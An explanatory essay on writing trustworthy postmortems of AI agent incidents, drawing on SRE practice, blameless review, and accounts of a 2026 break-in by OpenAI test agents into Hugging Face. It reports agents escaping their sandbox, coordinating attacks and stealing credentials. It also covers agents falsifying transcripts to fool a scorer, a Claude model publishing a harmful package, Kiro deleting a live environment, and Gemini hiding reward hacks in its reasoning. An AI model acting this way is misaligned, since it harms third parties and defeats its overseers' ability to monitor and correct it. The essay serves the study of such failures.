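# Writing trustworthy postmortems of AI agent incidents

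## What a postmortem is, and how agent failures differ

A postmortem is a written account of what went wrong, why, and what will change as a result. Software companies took the word from medicine, where it means examining a dead body to find the cause of death. Some call it a retrospective, an incident review or a root cause analysis, according to O'Reilly's *Postmortems*, a chapter for working engineers. Postmortems usually cover outages, such as a website going down for an hour.

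By 2026, postmortems also covered AI agents. In July of that year, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into another company's servers. Over the following weeks, both companies published accounts of how it happened. Readers have to decide how far to believe such accounts, because the organisation that wrote one often ran the system that failed, holds most of the evidence and has a reputation to protect.

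### Agents and their records

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it takes actions as well as writing text. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next command. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or hits a limit. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the model's instructions, tools, permissions and limits.

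Each run leaves a transcript, which records the instructions, the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), its actions and their results. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, likens the chain of thought to "thinking aloud". The comparison is fair, but people who think aloud can be wrong about why they act, and a chain of thought may likewise not reflect what caused the action that follows it.

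An incident is an event in which an agent's actions caused harm or crossed a boundary that someone had set for it. The definition includes crossed boundaries because agents often cross one before they cause harm. In May 2026, two months before the break-in, one of OpenAI's agents left a note for other agents that it was supposed to have no way of contacting. This was an incident even though it caused no harm.

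### The postmortem in software engineering

Postmortems became routine in software through site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of running large online services, which Google developed and then described in a book. The book's fifteenth chapter, *Postmortem Culture*, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps people took to limit or end it, its root causes, and the follow-up actions meant to keep it from recurring. *Conduct thorough postmortems*, Google Cloud's advice to its customers, repeats this definition almost word for word. A rewritten edition of the book came out in October 2026, but Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* page still sends readers to the original chapter on postmortems.

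Postmortems cost time, so Google's teams choose when to write one. The common triggers are:

- downtime or degraded service that users can see, beyond some threshold;
- any loss of data;
- an intervention by the on-call engineer, for instance to undo a release;
- a fix that took longer than a set time;
- a failure of monitoring, which usually means that a person found the problem by hand.

Anyone with a stake in the event may also ask for a postmortem. Google advises teams to settle these criteria before an incident, so that everyone knows when a report is due. Settling them early also makes it harder to decide, after an embarrassing failure, that it was too small to write up. But Google wrote the list for services that stop working. An agent that quietly sends a note to other agents causes no outage or data loss, and of the five triggers, only the one about monitoring comes close to covering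 this case.

Google's *Example Postmortem* shows what goes into the document, using an imaginary outage. Someone discovers a new Shakespeare sonnet, people rush to a Shakespeare search engine, and the service goes down for 66 minutes. The report opens with a summary and an estimate of the impact (1.21 billion lost queries, no lost revenue). It then lists the root causes and, in a separate entry, the trigger. The software had always leaked a little of a limited resource when a search contained a word Shakespeare never used, but this happened too rarely for anyone to notice. The trigger was a surge of searches for such a word. Two more entries record how engineers detected the outage and how they ended it.

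A table lists the follow-up actions, each with a type (such as to prevent a recurrence or to limit the harm from one), a named owner and, in most cases, a tracking number. Google warns in a footnote that knee-jerk actions often turn out to be too extreme or too costly. A lessons section covers what went well, what went wrong and, for near misses, "where we got lucky". The postmortem ends with a minute-by-minute timeline that includes the responders' own mistakes, such as an arithmetic error on a whiteboard.

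A group of senior engineers reviews the first draft. They ask whether the authors kept the key data and assessed the impact fully, whether the root cause goes deep enough, whether the action plan and its priorities are right, and whether the people affected have heard the outcome. "An unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed," in Google's words. The approved document then goes to a wider audience inside the company and into a searchable store of past incidents. The process depends on reviews being blameless, meaning that they explain people's decisions by what they knew and do not punish honest accounts. Google credits the practice with fewer outages, though the chapter gives no figures to support this. The whole process is internal, and the reviewers are colleagues of the people whose work they review.

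*Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a new chapter on major outages in which no single component has failed. It opens with a day in 2019 when people using Google Maps mostly could not find places in Japan. Google's engineers wrote a thorough postmortem that clearly explained the underlying problems, but the chapter still argues for methods that go beyond reacting to failures.

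### What a postmortem is for

The most obvious purpose of a postmortem is to prevent the same failure from happening again, which is why it includes a table of actions.

A postmortem also has a wider aim, which is to help people learn. A writer for LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, complains that company leaders expect a postmortem to end in a checklist, when its real value is the knowledge it spreads. The writer's test of success is whether, when something similar happens six months later, somebody remembers the right command or the right colleague to call and resolves the problem before it grows. Google also tries to spread this knowledge by running reading clubs for old postmortems and having new engineers role-play past incidents. A report may list twelve completed fixes without teaching readers how the system behaves, or explain an incident well without leading to a fix.

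Accountability means that someone answers to the people entitled to an explanation of the incident, such as customers, the owners of damaged systems, a board or a regulator. The SRE template provides for this only in part, because it assigns an owner to each repair but deliberately does not assign one to the failure.

Publishing a postmortem adds a fourth purpose, protecting the organisation's reputation. Rootly, a company that sells incident-management software, describes the private postmortem as candid and analytical, with full technical and organisational context and a review for technical accuracy. It describes the public version as a high-level account of cause and prevention, written in a "clear, accountable, and reassuring" tone, that also goes through communications and legal review. A speaker at an SRE conference run by USENIX, a computing association, gave two good reasons to publish.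 Written reports help improve the whole industry, and customers appreciate the openness, though this second reason also concerns reputation.

A postmortem usually serves several purposes at once. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the first public statement about the July break-in, is just over a thousand words long. In it, the company lists the weaknesses it has closed, advises other defenders to have their own AI model ready for investigations, reports that it has informed the police, apologises for the disruption, and tells users that it has found no tampering with the public models on its site. That last statement is what users most need to know, and it also reassures them. A reassuring sentence in a public postmortem isn't a sign of dishonesty, but it does mean the writers had more than one reason to include it.

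### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI attacked it unintentionally while running ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard test) of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To pass a task, an agent must use a particular weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible. For 198 of them, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident.

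The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full ability. The agents could fetch software packages from one shared internal service, a copy of Artifactory that OpenAI hosted itself. An experimental model that OpenAI kept for internal research did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, did the rest.

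The sequence below follows OpenAI's August 26 technical report and the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. Others find such notes, and an improvised message board grows up. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the package service. Around this time an internal team sees an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access. |
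| June 26–27 | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raises an alert the next day. Responders trace the activity to the evaluation, and the on-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| July 4–7 | Heavy agent activity knocks the package service out. Responders find the compromise and rebuild the service, which also wipes the message board. Evaluations resume on July 7. |
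| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet again and set up a new message board. |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them on the board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. It does not know which model was behind it. |
| July 19–20 | An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network starts an investigation, which connects OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later. |
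| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part. |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report. Outside investigators publish theirs. |

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took full control of at least one underlying machine, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for other systems, including the company's internal messaging. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

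The outside investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

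The public learned this in stages. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary, named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and said the models had been looking for solutions to the test. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. An update on July 28 added that the stronger model was a research prototype never meant for release, and that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face published its own 23-page technical postmortem at about the same time, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI staff spoke about the events of May at a security conference on August 5.

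The August reports also revised the account of what the agents were trying to do. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents could already produce the flags by a trick, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject flags they had not earned. OpenAI added that its scorer did not check whether flags had been earned, so the break-in could not have raised any agent's score.

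### What is new when an agent fails

The bug in Google's imaginary outage behaves the same way every time: the software leaks whenever someone searches for a word that is missing from Shakespeare. Agents are less consistent, because a language model picks each piece of text partly by chance, and small early differences grow over a run of many hours. Two of the July agents had the same task, but one set up the message board, while the other found it about ten hours later and became its chief coordinator, handing out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, but OpenAI also published the reasoning of some that declined to take part. One of them wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." So "why did the agent do it?" can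 mean either why one run went as it did or why so many runs went the same way. OpenAI's finding that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to reason helps answer the second question, but explains little about any particular agent.

Agents also write down reasons as they go, so a transcript holds text from the moment before each action. An engineer explains an outage from memory, some days later, knowing how it ended. For July, the outside team received about 1,300 transcripts, as Forlini reports, and OpenAI searched millions of training and evaluation runs. Nobody can read that much, so investigators have AI models do most of the reading. Hugging Face did the same with the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events, and estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. Using models adds another source of error. Wijk and colleagues warn that their automatic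 classifier was especially poor at telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, and they merged the two categories in their charts.

Investigators can come close to replaying an agent's failure with one detail changed, which they can't do with a human error. In a method called resampling, they restart the model many times from a chosen point in a transcript and count how often it takes the same action. After the incident, OpenAI ran a broader test that measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold under the harness and standing instructions of its public ChatGPT product, a large effect from parts of the system outside the model. This result comes from OpenAI's own experiments, some of which the company calls preliminary, and rerunning a single agent does not recreate the thousand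 others that were posting on the board. OpenAI has also encrypted the research model and restricted its use, so outsiders can repeat the test only with the company's help.

Unlike a crashed server, an AI agent can try to edit its own log to look better. Some of the July agents did, because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering, and in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the team found places where the recorded action was not the one the agent had taken. All of the cases were small, and wherever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer rather than a human reader. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors finally see. These accounts can both be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the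 outside team had, or if OpenAI's staff were looking at other cases. Either way, an investigator of agents has to check the record before relying on it, as a fraud examiner would.

Finally, an agent incident tends to involve several companies. In the July incident, OpenAI supplied the models and the harness, outside researchers wrote the benchmark, and JFrog made Artifactory, the package service whose flaws let the agents escape. The agents launched part of the attack from a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing company, and stored material in an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. The investigation was also affected by other companies' products. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so the staff switched to an openly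 downloadable model on their own machines.

The evidence was scattered in the same way. Hugging Face had a log of what the intruder did but didn't know whose model it was. OpenAI had the transcripts, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The connection emerged three days later, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, warned Hugging Face to replace them, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder.

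## Blamelessness and accountability

Some of the evidence about the July break-in exists only in people's memories. Logs can show when the June alert reached OpenAI's on-call staff and what they typed when they advised letting the evaluation run. To learn what they thought the alert meant, an investigator has to ask them. Blameless review starts from the practical point that people will answer more freely if an honest answer can't get them fired.

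### The argument for blameless review

In 2012 John Allspaw, then head of technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, published the best-known argument for blamelessness in software engineering on the company's engineering blog. He later reposted the essay on his personal blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Many of its ideas come from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, whose book *Just Culture* (2007) is about how an organisation can build a "just culture", one that learns from mistakes and still holds people to account.

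Allspaw wants engineers to describe what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they had assumed, and how they understood the order of events at the time. Monitoring systems can often supply the actions and effects, but the argument for blamelessness starts from the expectations and assumptions, which only the engineer can supply.

Engineers who expect a reprimand have a reason to leave details out of a postmortem. Allspaw describes a cycle in which a company punishes or shames someone for an error, and engineers then trust their managers less and keep quiet to protect themselves. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, engineers hear less about faults that haven't yet caused trouble, and errors become more likely. The harm spreads beyond one investigation because colleagues who had nothing to do with the original error also go quiet.

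The last premise is that people's choices usually made sense to them at the time, given their goals, their knowledge and where their attention was. Dekker calls this "local rationality". If that's right, punishing one engineer does little for safety, because the next engineer in the same position will probably do the same thing. Dekker calls the opposite view, that a company can get rid of error by getting rid of careless people, the "Bad Apple Theory".

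This premise can't show that nobody ever deserves blame. Allspaw defends it by pointing out that people wouldn't have taken an action that made no sense to them. But that is true almost by definition, and it is just as true of an engineer who skips a safety check to get home early. Allspaw also quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who denies that accidents happen because people gamble and lose. Yet one of Hollnagel's explanations is that the person thought the hoped-for result was worth the risk, which sounds like a gamble. The premise works better as advice to investigators, who should find out how a choice looked to the person making it.

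The points about information and fear are stronger because they don't depend on what anyone deserves. Even if an engineer deserves punishment, the company may gain more from a full account of the incident than from punishing them.

Allspaw borrows a distinction from the book *Behind Human Error* between the "first story" and the "second story" of an accident. For the June alert, the first story is that the on-call staff should have stopped the evaluation. A second story would explain why continuing looked reasonable to them: what they learned from the alert, whether they had the authority to stop the run, and how often similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. A company can act on the second story by rewriting the alert or changing who may halt a run, whereas with only the first story it can do little except tell people to be more careful.

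### What people still answer for

People are still responsible for their actions under a blameless process. Allspaw asks whether everyone gets off the hook and answers "No", then "Well, maybe", because it depends on what they are excused from. Engineers at Etsy aren't punished for an honest mistake, but they must give their colleagues a detailed account of it, and the company expects them to help design the repair. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability". Dekker contrasts it with backward-looking accountability, which looks for someone to blame.

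Some Etsy staff went further and emailed the whole company about their own errors, which many people would find harder than a private reprimand. In *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, Chad Dickerson, then Etsy's chief executive, describes emails in which people explain what they did wrong so that others won't repeat it.

Some conduct also falls outside the protection. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason proposed a series of questions for identifying it. They ask whether the person intended the harm, was drunk or drugged, or knowingly broke a safety rule, and if so, whether the rule was clear and workable. Someone who knowingly breaks a workable rule may have been reckless. If the rule was unworkable, the problem lies mainly with the organisation that wrote it.

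Reason then applies the aviation psychologist Neil Johnston's substitution test. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone in the same line of work, with similar training and experience, who sees events unfold in the same way. If the replacement would probably have done the same, blaming the person achieves nothing and hides a weakness in the system. If the replacement would have acted differently, the investigator checks for gaps in training or selection before concluding that the person was negligent.

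Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, whether or not harm follows. An engineer who switches off the monitoring on a dangerous test because the alerts are annoying may have been reckless, but one who causes even a large outage by mistyping a command hasn't.

OpenAI could apply the substitution test to the June decision by showing the alert to several engineers of similar experience who don't know what happened next. If most of them would also have let the evaluation run, disciplining the staff on duty would not have prevented the break-in. That result would excuse the individuals, but it wouldn't show that the practice was sound. When a whole team is used to dismissing alerts, any substitute from that team will do the same, and the postmortem's finding is then the team's habit.

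Dekker's deeper worry about all such tests is that someone has to decide where honest mistakes end and recklessness begins, because the facts alone don't settle it. It therefore matters a great deal who decides. A manager who set an impossible deadline, for example, has an interest in calling a shortcut reckless. Allspaw would rely on the people who do the work to say where acceptable behaviour ends, since managers can't work this out alone. That helps, although close colleagues have loyalties of their own.

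### Evidence that protection brings out reports

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reports that hospital units with better-rated leadership had more detected medication errors. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, had expected better teams to make fewer errors. Edmondson studied eight nursing units in two hospitals. Over six months, investigators gathered errors from patients' charts and from staff, and a survey asked staff about their team and its manager. The rate of detected errors in the highest unit was about ten times the rate in the lowest.

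Edmondson suspected that the good units were simply more willing to talk about errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey scores, observed the units and interviewed staff about how openly people discussed mistakes. The researcher's ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors.

The study is small and observational, so it can't show that openness caused the extra reports, but it does show how misleading a count of reported errors can be. Likewise, an AI company that discloses three agent incidents may have had more of them than a competitor that discloses none, or it may have looked harder.

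Aviation offers evidence on a much larger scale. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can suspend a pilot's licence, pays for the system but leaves NASA to run it, because people were more likely to trust a body with no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report.

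The FAA will also generally waive the fine or suspension if someone breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, though it may still record the violation. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents don't qualify. By the early 2020s, NASA had received well over 1.5 million reports. This suggests that many people will report on themselves when they believe the promise, but there is no comparison group. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't establish how common a problem is.

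Denmark comes closer to a before-and-after test. In 2001, its parliament passed a law that protected aviation staff from punishment if they reported an incident within 72 hours, unless it involved an accident, sabotage or drug or alcohol abuse. The law also made it an offence to break the confidentiality of a report. Danish air traffic control received 15 reports in the year before the new system began and 980 in its first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network.

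A jump that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but protection was only one of the changes. The law also made reporting compulsory, so controllers could get into trouble for staying silent, and managers campaigned for them to take part. The figures don't show how much each change contributed. They also count only reports, which are weak evidence of whether flying became safer.

There is fairly good evidence that people tell investigators more when they feel safe, but thinner evidence that the extra information prevents accidents. The aviation schemes also work somewhat differently from a blameless postmortem in a software company. Danish controllers could rely on a law, and American pilots could rely on a published rule and an independent agency. A software engineer usually has only an employer's promise, which the employer can break if an incident becomes embarrassing enough.

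### Objections

A review that never faults anyone may protect senior managers. If managers cut the staff who read alerts, a postmortem might record this as "limited monitoring capacity" and omit that someone made the decision. Defenders of blameless review can reply that a second story traces an engineer's choice back to the budgets and deadlines that shaped it. Allspaw's argument allows a report to describe a manager's decision and its consequences.

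The reply is sound, but it requires reviewers who can write about their own bosses. An on-call engineer needs the protection of a blameless review because someone more powerful could punish them for being candid. A chief executive has much less to fear from colleagues and may decide what the company publishes. It would be reasonable to promise the engineer immunity for an honest account and still expect the executive to answer to a board or a regulator.

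Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two American doctors who work on patient safety, supported blameless review for most errors, but argued in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009) that hospitals had stretched it to cover plain disregard of simple rules. Their main example was hand-washing, which many hospital staff skipped long after their hospitals had installed dispensers and trained everyone. They proposed penalties, including short suspensions, for people who kept skipping it. Reason's questions allow for this, since the rule is clear and workable and the staff know it. The dispute is about how long an organisation should keep improving the system before penalising people. For example, an AI company faces the same choice if engineers keep skipping a quick check that a test environment is offline.

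J. Paul Reed, who advises companies on incident reviews, doubts that blamelessness is possible. Reed writes in TechBeacon, a site for IT professionals, that there is "no such thing as a blameless postmortem", because people blame others and themselves to get rid of painful feelings. Telling them not to only makes them hide the blame. Reed prefers "blame-aware" reviews, in which the group admits the urge to blame, lets people express it productively, and keeps steering the discussion past it. An engineer who says "it was all my fault" also needs steering, because self-blame ends the inquiry as quickly as blaming others does.

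Reed traces the urge to blame to millions of years of evolution, a claim that rests mainly on a talk by Brené Brown, a researcher in social work. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide from a company that sells incident-response software, repeats the claim without adding evidence. Reed's own experience at one company is more persuasive. Postmortems there stayed hostile despite a blameless policy and real efforts to improve them, because a senior vice president was holding a separate weekly meeting where managers had to explain outages and "take responsibility". The managers used the postmortems to gather material to use against each other in that meeting.

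In practice, Reed and Allspaw hold similar views. Allspaw accepts that biases will keep distorting people's judgement, and asks reviewers to work against them. Reed's lasting contribution is the warning that a report without blame may come from a team that has learned to leave blame, and some of the facts, out of the document.

### When a company calls its own account blameless

On July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reported a similar problem. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environment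 it was using.

Anthropic writes that many factors contributed, but that "we're approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". It calls this consistent with a "blameless postmortem culture".

This stretches the idea, because Allspaw's essay describes an employer promising not to punish an engineer, while here a company is telling the public how it will treat a supplier. Doing so is still sensible. Irregular was conducting its own investigation and held some of the evidence, and a supplier that expects its customer to blame it in public has the same motive to keep quiet as an engineer who fears punishment.

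But with the words "as if", Anthropic accepts the work of repair without stating how much of the fault was its own. Elsewhere in the post, it writes more specifically that neither company had noticed the open connection and that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Those details help an outside reader judge what happened, whereas the word "blameless" doesn't and may even suggest that it is rude to ask who was at fault.

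The argument for blamelessness partly applies to a company that publicly discloses its own failures. The company has information that nobody else has, and it may withhold some for fear of lawsuits or lost customers. Anthropic also chose to search 141,006 test runs, and it found break-ins that the two organisations it reached had not noticed. If the public punishes only the companies that search and disclose, other companies will learn not to search.

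But in every scheme described above, the party that could punish is the one that agrees not to. An employer can promise its engineers immunity, and the FAA can waive a pilot's fine, but a company can't excuse itself on behalf of the organisations its models broke into. The FAA's disclosure programme for airlines shows what a fair arrangement with a company might look like. An airline can avoid a fine for an unintentional violation if it reports the violation promptly, before the FAA discovers it, and carries out a repair that the FAA checks. The public has no comparable way to check a company's blog post.

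Blamelessness therefore belongs inside the company, where it protects the people who ran the tests. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that gives METR access to its employees and allows those employees to share confidential information. The agreement comes closer to Allspaw's purpose because staff can explain what they knew to someone who doesn't employ them.

### When the agent is a model

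The July post also described the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and operations than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems as well: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Faulting the model is consistent with blameless principles because a model's tendencies are part of the system under investigation, like a bad alert or a missing check. Readers need to know about them, even if leaving them out would seem kinder.

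The substitution test is useful here, and investigators can run it rather than just imagine the result. If a substitute behaves better, circumstances alone don't explain the failure. Anthropic reports that in all four relevant runs, one of its older models, Opus 4.7, eventually recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real, but never stopped for that reason. In a different incident, a newer research model reached the same conclusion and stopped. But the two models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and Anthropic rightly warns against treating the incidents as a controlled comparison. A fairer test would resample several models from the same point in the same transcript.

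Anthropic also compares a model with a person when discussing the remaining incident, in which Mythos 5 published a harmful software package to a public registry and 15 real systems ran it. The company thinks a human participant who had gone to such lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer just a test, so the model fails what Reason calls the substitution test. The next step is much the same as for an employee, which would be to look for gaps in training, and Anthropic promises more training on this behaviour.

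The remaining argument is about fear. An experiment at Google seems at first to show that models, like engineers, say less when they are punished for honesty. During training, developers score a model's attempts and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The experiment concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally also penalised the model's chain of thought.

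Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that the model failed to mention 11.2 per cent of its reward hacks in its reasoning at the start of training and 36.4 per cent by the end. Hacking-related words became 61 per cent less frequent while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent, so anyone who had watched only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking.

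If the signs of hacking track the true number of hacks, hacks increased by roughly 26% over the run. For every 100 hacks at the start, those the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. The run was small, and Google did not release any model from it. But in a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely explanation for the change.

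*The Most Forbidden Technique*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a similar result from earlier research, in which models whose reasoning was put under strong pressure learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking.

The resemblance to frightened staff is real, but it is limited in ways that matter to an investigator. A frightened engineer knows what happened and decides not to tell, so the full story may come out if the company later offers immunity. Google's result doesn't require the model to fear anything or keep a secret. Training made some kinds of text less likely, and there may be no fuller account for immunity to bring out. Removing the penalty would stop the pressure, but it wouldn't by itself undo the training.

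An employer often learns about a mistake from the person who made it, so punishing the mistake also punishes the confession. A developer can often detect a model's shortcut from its code or results, and can penalise the shortcut without scoring what the model wrote about it. Google gives the accidental run as an example of why it avoids penalising a model's reasoning.

But leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee an honest record. Even at the start of Google's run, the model failed to mention about one in nine of its hacks. An engineer with immunity is at least trying to answer an investigator's questions, whereas a model produces its chain of thought while working toward an action, not to answer questions about it.

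A postmortem that relies on a transcript should state whether training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning, because this affects how much a reader can infer from what the reasoning leaves out. Follow-up actions need the same care, because if a company trains its model on the incident transcripts and penalises passages where the agent discusses crossing a boundary, the next agent may cross the boundary without discussing it.

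## How public accounts shift responsibility

A blameless review can end without naming a culprit, because its readers are colleagues who mainly want the problem fixed. Outsiders want to know who was responsible, and a company writing publicly about its own failure has a stake in whom they blame. The company can describe its own conduct in blameless terms and still shift responsibility to a supplier, an employee or a machine.

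### Scapegoats and self-serving explanations

Scapegoating means putting more blame on a person or thing than its part in an event justifies, so that others escape their share. The word comes from a ritual in Leviticus in which a priest lays the people's sins on a goat and sends it into the wilderness. Unlike the goat, the scapegoat in an incident report has usually done something wrong, which makes scapegoating harder to spot.

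Self-serving attribution is the tendency to credit successes to one's own ability and attribute failures to circumstances. It can be sincere, and it doesn't require blaming anyone, since a company can point to the economy or the weather.

Accounts of agent incidents tend to move responsibility to one of five places:

- the operator, who ran the agent or followed its advice;
- the supplier, whose product contained a flaw;
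- the test environment, which misled the agent or let it out;
- the "rogue" model, as if it had turned against its developer;
- bad luck, in the form of an unlikely combination of events.

All five can be real causes, but an account that stops at any of them leaves out the decision behind it. Managers decide what an operator may do alone, customers decide how thoroughly to check a supplier, and the way a developer trains a model shapes how it tends to behave.

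In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest an automated system may take the blame when it fails, and so protect the technology, despite having had little control over it. Elish names this position after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Public discussion centred on the pilots' error, although years of automated flying had given them little practice at flying by hand.

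In *Distancing Through Differencing* (2006), Richard Cook and David Woods, who studied how complex systems fail, describe how people who hear about an accident elsewhere list the ways their own workplace differs and conclude that they have nothing to learn. Cook and Woods studied a chemical fire at a factory whose owner had already had a similar fire at a plant abroad. Staff had dismissed the earlier fire because they saw that plant and its workers as unlike their own. Such differences may well be real, but it is a mistake to stop looking for lessons after listing them.

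Two studies from 1983 measured how companies explain their results. *Attributions in the Board Room*, by James Bettman and Barton Weitz, analysed 181 letters to shareholders from annual reports for 1972, a good year for business, and 1974, a bad one. Companies were more likely to attribute bad results than good ones to causes that were external, temporary and beyond their control. *The Justification of Organizational Performance*, by Barry Staw and two colleagues, analysed 81 such letters. Successful and unsuccessful companies both took credit for good news, and share prices tended to do better afterwards when companies took more credit, which may mean that investors believed the letters.

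Neither study shows that the companies were dishonest. Oil prices had roughly quadrupled by early 1974, so a company that blamed the economy that year may have been right. Companies also plan to succeed, so a failure is more likely than a success to involve something they didn't plan. The findings give readers a reason to check an external explanation, but not to reject it.

### Amazon and "user error"

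Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. In December 2025, an outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, what they are spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro make changes without oversight, causing at least two outages. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes one of the newspaper's four sources, a senior AWS employee, as saying the engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". The agent had reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that managers had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use for Kiro.

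Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. Someone had wrongly set up a role (a set of permissions), which Amazon argued could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. The company called the event extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and no customer had enquired about it. It also called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

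Amazon's argument resembles the substitution test, with the tool in place of the person. If the engineers had used a different tool, the faulty permissions would still have been there. This shows that the permissions were a problem, but not that a person with the same permissions would have deleted a live environment to fix a fault. Amazon's post doesn't describe what Kiro did. "User error" and "AI" can both be causes, since a person may give an agent too much power and the agent may then use it badly.

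This account puts the engineer in Elish's crumple zone, where they take blame that might otherwise fall on a product Amazon sells. But Amazon also changed its process by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that engineers could previously get this access without a colleague's check. Somebody had decided that this was safe enough, and Amazon's post doesn't discuss that decision.

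In March, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, a document prepared for a meeting on the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

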